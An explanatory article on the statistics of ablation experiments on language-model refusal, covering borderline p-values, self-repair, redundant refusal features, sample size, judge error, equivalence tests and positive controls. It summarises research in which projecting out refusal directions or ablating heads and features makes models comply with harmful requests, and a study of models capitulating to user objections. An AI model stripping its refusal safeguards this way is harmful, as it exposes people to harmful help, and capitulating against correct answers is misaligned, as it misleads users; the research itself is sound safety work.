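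The strongest result in the researchers' earlier paper also disappeared when the wording varied. That paper used one fixed sentence for each kind of objection. In Llama-1B, sounding upset was far more effective than expressing doubt (corrected p = 0.001), while in Qwen-1.5B the opposite was true (corrected p = 0.040). The November study used five versions of each objection. The borderline result in Qwen-1.5B held up (p = 0.013), but the much stronger one in Llama-1B did not, with 30 questions favouring one side and 35 the other. The original p-value of 0.001 accounted for chance in which questions the researchers had drawn, but not for the possibility that the effect was specific to one sentence.

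In Llama-8B, the software used for ablation caused repetitive loops in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% for the standard software. The loops were equally common with and without the ablation, so they should not have created a false difference, but the null result comes from a model that was not working normally. The remaining problem was a significance formula that assumed a normal distribution and ruled out attention heads that passed a stricter permutation test.

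The judge's errors also make a result near the threshold hard to interpret. The judge agreed with a human reader on 162 of 200 answers, for a kappa of 0.707. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.70, and one more disagreement would have put the judge just below it. The human reader was one of the authors, and all 200 answers came from the two small models used in the earlier paper, so the check is weakest for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that matter most to the conclusion. Even so, a judge that reads for meaning is much better than text matching. In the earlier paper, searching for the correct answer's name underestimated capitulation by 18 and 24 points, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars".

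### Why barely significant effects tend to be too large

An estimate passes the 0.05 threshold only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error for Qwen-7B is 1.8 points, so the estimated change must be at least 3.5 points. If the true drop were 2.5 points, a study of this size could detect it only by overestimating it. About 28% of such studies would pass the threshold, and their estimates would average 4.6 points, nearly twice the true drop.

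The exaggeration shrinks when a study has enough data to detect the effect reliably. With the same standard error and a true drop of 5.5 points, about 86% of studies would pass the threshold, and the estimates from those studies would average 6.0 points. The measured drop of 4.8 points in Qwen-7B is compatible with either case. A second run on new questions would give a fairer estimate if the researchers reported it whether or not it was significant.

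Reporting the effect of the highest-ranked of many components exaggerates it in the same way, unless researchers measure it again on new requests.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Suppose the researcher with 5 lost refusals rereads some of the vaguer answers and decides that one more of them is compliance, which lowers p to 0.031. The new label may well be correct. But if p had been 0.031 from the start, the researcher would probably not have reread anything, and would not have found any refusals mislabeled as compliance.

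The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, warns that this problem arises whenever researchers choose what to present based on the results, even if they haven't run several tests. The statement asks researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored, every decision about data collection and every p-value they calculated.

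An ablation study involves many such choices, including which replacement value and judge to use, how to treat garbled answers, and which requests to exclude. If a researcher runs two reasonable, nearly independent analyses and reports whichever gives the lower p-value, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to almost 10%.

Preregistration removes this freedom by recording the choices before the data exist. Aamir and Bin Adil publicly recorded six hypotheses, the gate, the list of models and the order of the experiments. One of their predictions was that objections would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right at every model size. The smallest Qwen model flipped correct answers at five times the rate it corrected wrong ones, but for Qwen-14B the ratio was only 0.7. Because the prediction was on record, the researchers had to report that it had failed. They also kept their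 flawed formula for attention heads as the main analysis and reported the better test beside it, so readers can compare the results.

Preregistration protects only the claims in the plan. Aamir and Bin Adil registered a gate that sorts directions into pass and fail. By that standard the results are mixed, because only one of the two passing directions they ablated had an effect. The idea that the size of the margin matters fits these results better, but it needs testing on models that weren't used to form it.

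The plan also had a flaw. The researchers paired each question with each kind of objection only once, so when they compared a flip with a hold on the same question, the two episodes always involved different kinds of objection. The capitulation direction may therefore partly reflect the wording of the objections. The researchers noticed this afterwards and computed a separate direction for each kind of objection. These directions all pointed at least somewhat the same way, which is reassuring, though the researchers rightly label the check as unplanned.

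### Should there be a fixed threshold?

Statisticians disagree about what to do with borderline results. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposes lowering the default threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". Its main argument uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Under reasonable assumptions, p = 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4. If one hypothesis in eleven is true, the odds start at 1 to 10, and a Bayes factor of 3.4 raises them to about 1 to 3, so a result exactly at the threshold would still be more likely false than true. At p = 0.005, the Bayes factor is between 14 and 26.

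They also point to attempts to repeat published experiments. In psychology, 50% of the findings with p below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more data for the same chance of detecting an effect. For ablation, collecting more requests usually costs less than recruiting more people. With the exact paired test, a researcher would need at least 9 lost refusals with none gained, instead of 6.

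Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agree that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence but oppose replacing one arbitrary number with another. They argue that no one knows what share of tested hypotheses is true, and that results just below 0.05 may replicate badly because researchers adjusted their analyses to get below the threshold. They also note that the difference in replication rates for psychology has a p-value of 0.015, which would count as only suggestive under Benjamin and colleagues' own proposal. If journals keep favouring significant results, a stricter threshold will also make published effects more exaggerated. In the example with a true drop of 2.5 points, the estimates that passed 0.005 would average 5.9 points instead of 4.6.

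Lakens and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a threshold for each study, justify it before collecting data, and stop using the label "statistically significant". McShane, Gal and colleagues want to stop screening results by significance altogether, as they argued in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017). Gelman, a coauthor of that paper, later wrote in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (2024) that p-values are not useless and that the objection is to using significance as a filter.

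The American Statistical Association (ASA) has struggled to settle how significance thresholds should be used. Its 2016 statement rejects conclusions based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. In 2019, an editorial in one of its journals recommended dropping "p < 0.05" and "statistically significant" entirely, and the ASA's president set up a task force out of concern that people would take this for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values and significance tests as tools that should not be abandoned. It describes thresholds as helpful when a decision is required, as long as they reflect the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

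In ablation studies, choosing a threshold to suit the decision makes more sense than using a single number for every case, because the consequences of error vary so much. Suppose a developer wants to make a model smaller and tests whether removing a component would weaken refusal. Missing a real effect is the worse mistake, so a threshold of 0.10 or even 0.20 makes sense, and 5 lost refusals out of 100 would be reason enough to keep the component. By contrast, a researcher who has searched a thousand attention heads and wants to claim that one of them is responsible for refusal needs a far stricter threshold than 0.05.

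## What does it mean when removing a component changes nothing?

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and the model still refuses the same 50 harmful requests. The head may have nothing to do with refusal, but six other explanations fit the same result.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model does not use the component to refuse | Refusal holds up in all the tests below |
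| Another component does the same work | Removing both lowers refusal by more than the two separate drops combined |
| Later parts compensate for the loss | Holding later parts at their original values makes an effect appear |
| The replacement value kept the signal | Refusal falls when the value comes from a matched harmless request |
| The behaviour was too robust or too rare to change | An effect appears in the probability of refusal, or on requests that the model refuses about half the time |
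| The sample was too small | The confidence interval includes effects large enough to matter |
| The judge was too noisy | People who read the answers find changes that the judge missed |

Ablation can leave the signal intact even when it removes most of the visible difference between refusing and answering. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models to withhold the answer to a two-choice question. In two large Qwen models, the activations for withholding and answering differed mainly along one direction, yet projecting that direction out had almost no effect. Swapping in the whole activation from a run where the model answered did shift its preference between the two options. The null result therefore applied only to the direction, and the activations at those points still mattered.

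When a behaviour is robust, removing a component that contributes to it may barely change it. In *Perturbation Probing*, an ablation cut the logit gap by 64% but led to harmful help on only 3 of 520 prompts. An ablation may also have little visible effect when the behaviour was already rare, as with the vision-language model that refused only 5.7% of harmful images and so had few refusals to lose.

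### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between the names Mary and John. After they ablated the attention heads that copied the right name, other heads started copying it. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect, in a model trained without dropout.

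They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as a sentence that ends just before the name of an athlete's sport. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the most likely next word. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

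A small model shows how either change can hide a component. Let the output be

y = x + f

where x is the component's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is what later layers add. With a backup, f is 0 while x = u and becomes u when x is missing, so y is always u. With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. Ablating x changes nothing in either case, although x contributes u directly.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads instead of whole layers, and mostly used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined

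self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

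Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no other component responds, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

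Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, only because of the division. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe it as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Zero ablation can change the divisor especially strongly, so they suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor at its original value.

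They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

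Neither paper studied refusal, and both measured the logit of one token rather than a complete answer. Self-repair that only partly restores the logits can still leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 4 logits, and one head adds 5 to that lead. Without self-repair, removing the head would put compliance ahead by 1. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, refusal still leads by 2.5, and the refusal rate doesn't change.

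### Is refusal redundant?

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found parts of the refusal mechanism that are inactive until other parts are removed. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into features much as transcoders do for an MLP. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a set of features that, when removed together, made the model comply. This worked on about 70% of the prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B.

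In Llama, 77 of the 110 features in these sets were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing. Yet when the researchers left these inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it succeeded fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The features must have become active after the ablation removed the others. Testing them one at a time would therefore have shown no effect.

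Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features made Llama comply with no prompts and Gemma with five, so the result depends on which features are removed. But the inactive features are probably not backup detectors of harm. In Llama, about 72% of them became active on the marker that opens every text. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they are the same at this marker whatever the user asks, unless the researcher alters them. The ablation, rather than a harmful request, must therefore have activated these features there.

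These features may still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to the opening marker. When Prakash and colleagues turned the features up on harmless requests, Gemma called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. Llama only repeated the word "no". The evidence for hidden redundancy is therefore good, but some of the apparent redundancy may be a side effect of the intervention rather than a safeguard the model uses.

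A replication of the refusal-direction experiment in Llama-3.1-8B led to the broader claim that no single layer is necessary for refusal. It computed a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers and projected each one out of its own layer, which gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful prompts. The rate was 98% when the layer that had the largest effect when ablated alone was left intact.

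This shows that the ablation still works when it skips that layer, but it doesn't show that the model can refuse without the layer. Ablations in later layers can still remove whatever the spared layer writes along the refusal direction. The attack success rate was also so close to 100% that ablating one more layer could hardly have raised it. To test whether the layer is necessary, researchers would have to ablate it and leave the other 31 alone.

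*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a null result that looks like redundancy among attention heads. Gradient analysis of Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, suggested that attention in the last layer suppresses refusal. Halving that layer's attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. Editing or ablating the heads that seemed responsible made it refuse only 0 to 6% of those prompts, compared with 3% without any edit.

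In most of the head tests, Sarvam-30B was still reasoning when it reached the length limit and hadn't decided whether to refuse, so even an edit that worked perfectly could have scored close to zero. The null result might come from that limit, or refusal might depend on so many heads that removing a few makes no difference. In the whole-layer test, the model ran until it finished. Repeating that test with the shorter limit would show whether the head tests could have detected an effect. The head tests also measured only whether an edit increased refusal, so they don't show whether any component is necessary for the refusals the model already gives.

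### Removing several components together

When either of two components is enough on its own, as with the two detectors, researchers have to remove both to see the full effect. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), ablating 0.1% of MLP activations together lowered refusal by 32 to 85 percentage points in eight models. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating about 3% of attention heads in poorly aligned reasoning models brought the attack success rate below 10%. These heads had been suppressing refusal, so removing them made the models safer.

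Interventions at a single token position can mislead in the same way. When Liu and colleagues copied activations from a refusing run into an answering run at one position, the model never explicitly refused. When they copied them at three positions, it refused 84% of the time. This experiment tested sufficiency, but ablating one position can change nothing for the same reason if neighbouring positions also carry the signal.

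Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,024 heads form about 178 million groups of three. In iterative ablation, researchers instead test each component alone, remove the ones that matter, and test the rest again, as Li and colleagues did in their search for safety neurons. For 1,024 heads, three rounds take about 3,000 tests.

Iterative ablation can't start, however, if every important component has a perfect backup, because removing any one of them alone changes nothing. Researchers then need some other way to choose what to remove first, such as the size of each component's direct effect. In a 2025 preprint, Prakash and colleagues started with the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They report that the search still took several days of processor time on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

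Removing more components also does more general damage. Prakash and colleagues got degenerate answers from Llama when they removed too many features. Yin and colleagues rescaled the remaining output to keep its size stable and prevent this. Damage can also keep the attack success rate low, so joint ablations need a capability check and a comparison with a random ablation of the same size.

A joint effect also doesn't show that every component in the set contributes. If removing ten heads lowers refusal by 50 points, two of them might account for the whole drop. Researchers can identify which heads matter by restoring them one at a time or in pairs while the others stay ablated. If restoring one head brings refusal back, that head can support refusal without the other nine, but if it takes a pair, the two heads work together.

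### How many requests are enough?

A test on 50 requests can miss a small effect. If an ablation removes refusals on a fraction p of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no lost refusals among 50 is (1 − p)^50. This chance is 5% when p is 5.8%, so after zero changes in 50 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a good approximation of this limit. Bringing it below 1% would take 299 requests with no changes.

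Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose an ablation lowers the true refusal rate from 90% to 85%, and the researcher tests the intact and ablated models on separate groups of requests. For a two-sided test at 0.05, the number needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / 0.05²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The required sample is about 680 requests per group. With 100 per group, power is about 19%, so about four in five such studies would show no significant effect even though the ablation removed one refusal in 18.

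Giving both models the same requests greatly reduces the number needed. If ablation stops the model refusing 6% of requests and makes it refuse another 1%, about 220 requests give 80% power. If those shares are 10% and 5%, the refusal rate still falls by 5 points, but the test needs about 470 requests because more answers change in each direction. Researchers can estimate these shares in a small pilot before choosing the sample size.

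Researchers should calculate power for the smallest effect that would matter to them, which they can choose before they see any data. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect does not help, because a null result has a small measured effect and so always looks underpowered.

### How judge errors hide an effect

Random labelling errors make an ablation look weaker than it is. A judge's sensitivity here is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as something else. If both are 90% and the true refusal rate is R, the measured rate is

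0.9R + 0.1(1 − R) = 0.1 + 0.8R

A true fall from 90% to 80% then appears as a fall from 82% to 74%, which is 8 points instead of 10. The measured rates are also closer to 50%, where random variation is greater. If the test uses separate groups of requests, each group needs about 420 requests for 80% power, up from about 200. Dividing the measured fall by 0.8 corrects the estimate, but it also divides the width of the confidence interval by 0.8, so it recovers none of the lost power.

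This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors before and after ablation, which may not be true because an ablation often changes the kind of answer a model gives. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), one ablation changed the answers to harmful prompts from 100% formal refusals to 75% refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither. The measured fall in refusals would be 10 points if the judge counted deflections as refusals, and 25 points if it didn't. All the percentages are multiples of five, so there may have been only 20 prompts. If so, the p-values would be 0.5 for the 10-point fall and 0.0625 for the 25-point fall, and neither would be significant.

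The choice of measure can also make a large effect look negligible. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, refusal fell by 37 to 68 points in four Llama models, but another language model's ratings of how harmful the answers were rose by an average of only 6%. The paper describes the answers as coherent and useful, which is hard to reconcile with so small a rise. Many of the lost refusals may have become harmless advice. A researcher who used only the harmfulness score might have concluded that the ablation barely worked.

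### Testing for no meaningful effect

To argue that an ablation has no meaningful effect, researchers need a test designed for that claim, such as an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, so weak data can't make a component look unimportant.

The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a fall in refusal of δ or more, and the other to check whether the data rule out a rise of δ or more. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies between −δ and δ. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

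Suppose an ablation removes 4 refusals and adds 3 among 200 requests. The net fall is 0.5 points and its standard error is

√(4 + 3 − (4 − 3)²/200) / 200 = 0.013

or about 1.3 points. The 90% interval therefore runs from a rise of 1.7 points to a fall of 2.7. The ablation passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2, although an ordinary test would call it non-significant either way.

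The right margin depends on how often the model refuses harmful requests before the ablation. A 2-point fall from 60% may be unimportant, but a fall from 98% to 96% doubles the share of requests the model fails to refuse. It often makes sense to set the margin as a fraction of that failure rate. If a developer would accept at most a 25% increase in failures, the margin for a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests is half a percentage point.

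A researcher who wants to know how the model works, rather than whether a part is safe to remove, could base the margin on matched random ablations. If ablating ordinary heads changes refusal by up to 1 point, an effect of that size is little evidence that a particular head matters. The margin should also be smaller than the effects under study. The null result for Llama-8B in the capitulation study would fall within a 5-point margin, but so would the 4.8-point effect in Qwen-7B.

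Narrower margins require more requests. If 4% of answers change, equally often in each direction, a study needs about 140 requests for 80% power with a 5-point margin, 860 with a 2-point margin and 3,400 with a 1-point margin. Widening the margin afterwards because the data can't support the planned one defeats the purpose of the test.

If the only question is whether removing a component makes the model less safe, testing for a fall in refusal is enough. To show that the component has no net effect on refusal, researchers also need to test for a rise, because some components suppress refusal and removing them can increase it.

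### What a positive control adds

A positive control is an intervention that should have an effect, which researchers run to check that their experiment could have detected one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows why this is necessary. Kwon ablated each of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model separately, and the refusal rate never fell. A bug in the code could have produced the same result. Kwon then ablated a whole attention layer, but the model still refused everything, so a bug could not be ruled out.

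The code was working, because the model's logits changed substantially when he ablated one head and several times as much when he ablated the whole layer. When he ablated a different layer, the refusal rate fell to zero, but the answers were gibberish. His phrase list had counted any answer without an apology as a non-refusal. If he hadn't read the answers, he might have discarded a correct null result and reported a false positive.

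A change in the logits shows that the intervention affects the output, but not that the rest of the experiment can detect lost refusals. To check that it can, researchers need an intervention that makes the same model comply coherently with the same requests, as scored by the same judge. Projecting out a known refusal direction would often work. But an ablation that lowers the refusal rate by 80 percentage points doesn't show that the experiment could detect a drop of 5. A partial ablation, such as removing only a fraction of the direction, can produce a smaller drop to test this.

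Researchers can also test the judge separately on known cases. If they replace 5% of the refusals with compliant answers and the measured refusal rate doesn't fall by about 5 points, the judge would probably miss a real effect of that size. The replacements should include deflections, partial help and other replies that ablated models tend to give, because clear-cut compliance is easier to label.

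### When a null is evidence of absence

The weight of a null result depends on how likely it would have been if the effect were real. For a test at the 0.05 level, the ratio is

P(null | no effect) / P(null | effect) = 0.95 / (1 − power)

With 19% power, a null result is about 1.2 times as likely if the component has no effect as if it has a 5-point effect. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely should therefore put the probability of no effect at only 54%. With 80% power, the ratio is 4.75 and the probability rises to 83%. With 95% power, it rises to 95%. The starting odds also matter. Ruling out a large effect takes a much stronger null result for a head that several methods identified as important than for one chosen at random, which probably had no large effect to begin with.

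A null result is good evidence that removing a component makes no meaningful difference if the interval for the effect fits within a margin set in advance, a positive control shows that the experiment could have detected a relevant effect, and the replacement removes the signal. The conclusion covers only that component, that method of removal and requests like the ones tested. For example, Kwon's results support the claim that his model does not depend on any single attention head to refuse the kind of requests he used, but they don't show that attention heads play no part in refusal.

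To claim that a component has no role at all, researchers also have to rule out backups and self-repair. They can measure its direct effect and remove it together with its most likely substitutes, applying the same margin and positive control to those tests. They can't test every combination of components, so some uncertainty remains.

This distinction matters when a developer wants to remove a component to save computation. A component that looks unnecessary on ordinary requests can become essential once attackers get around its backup, as with the two detectors. The developer should therefore also test the smaller model against attacks.
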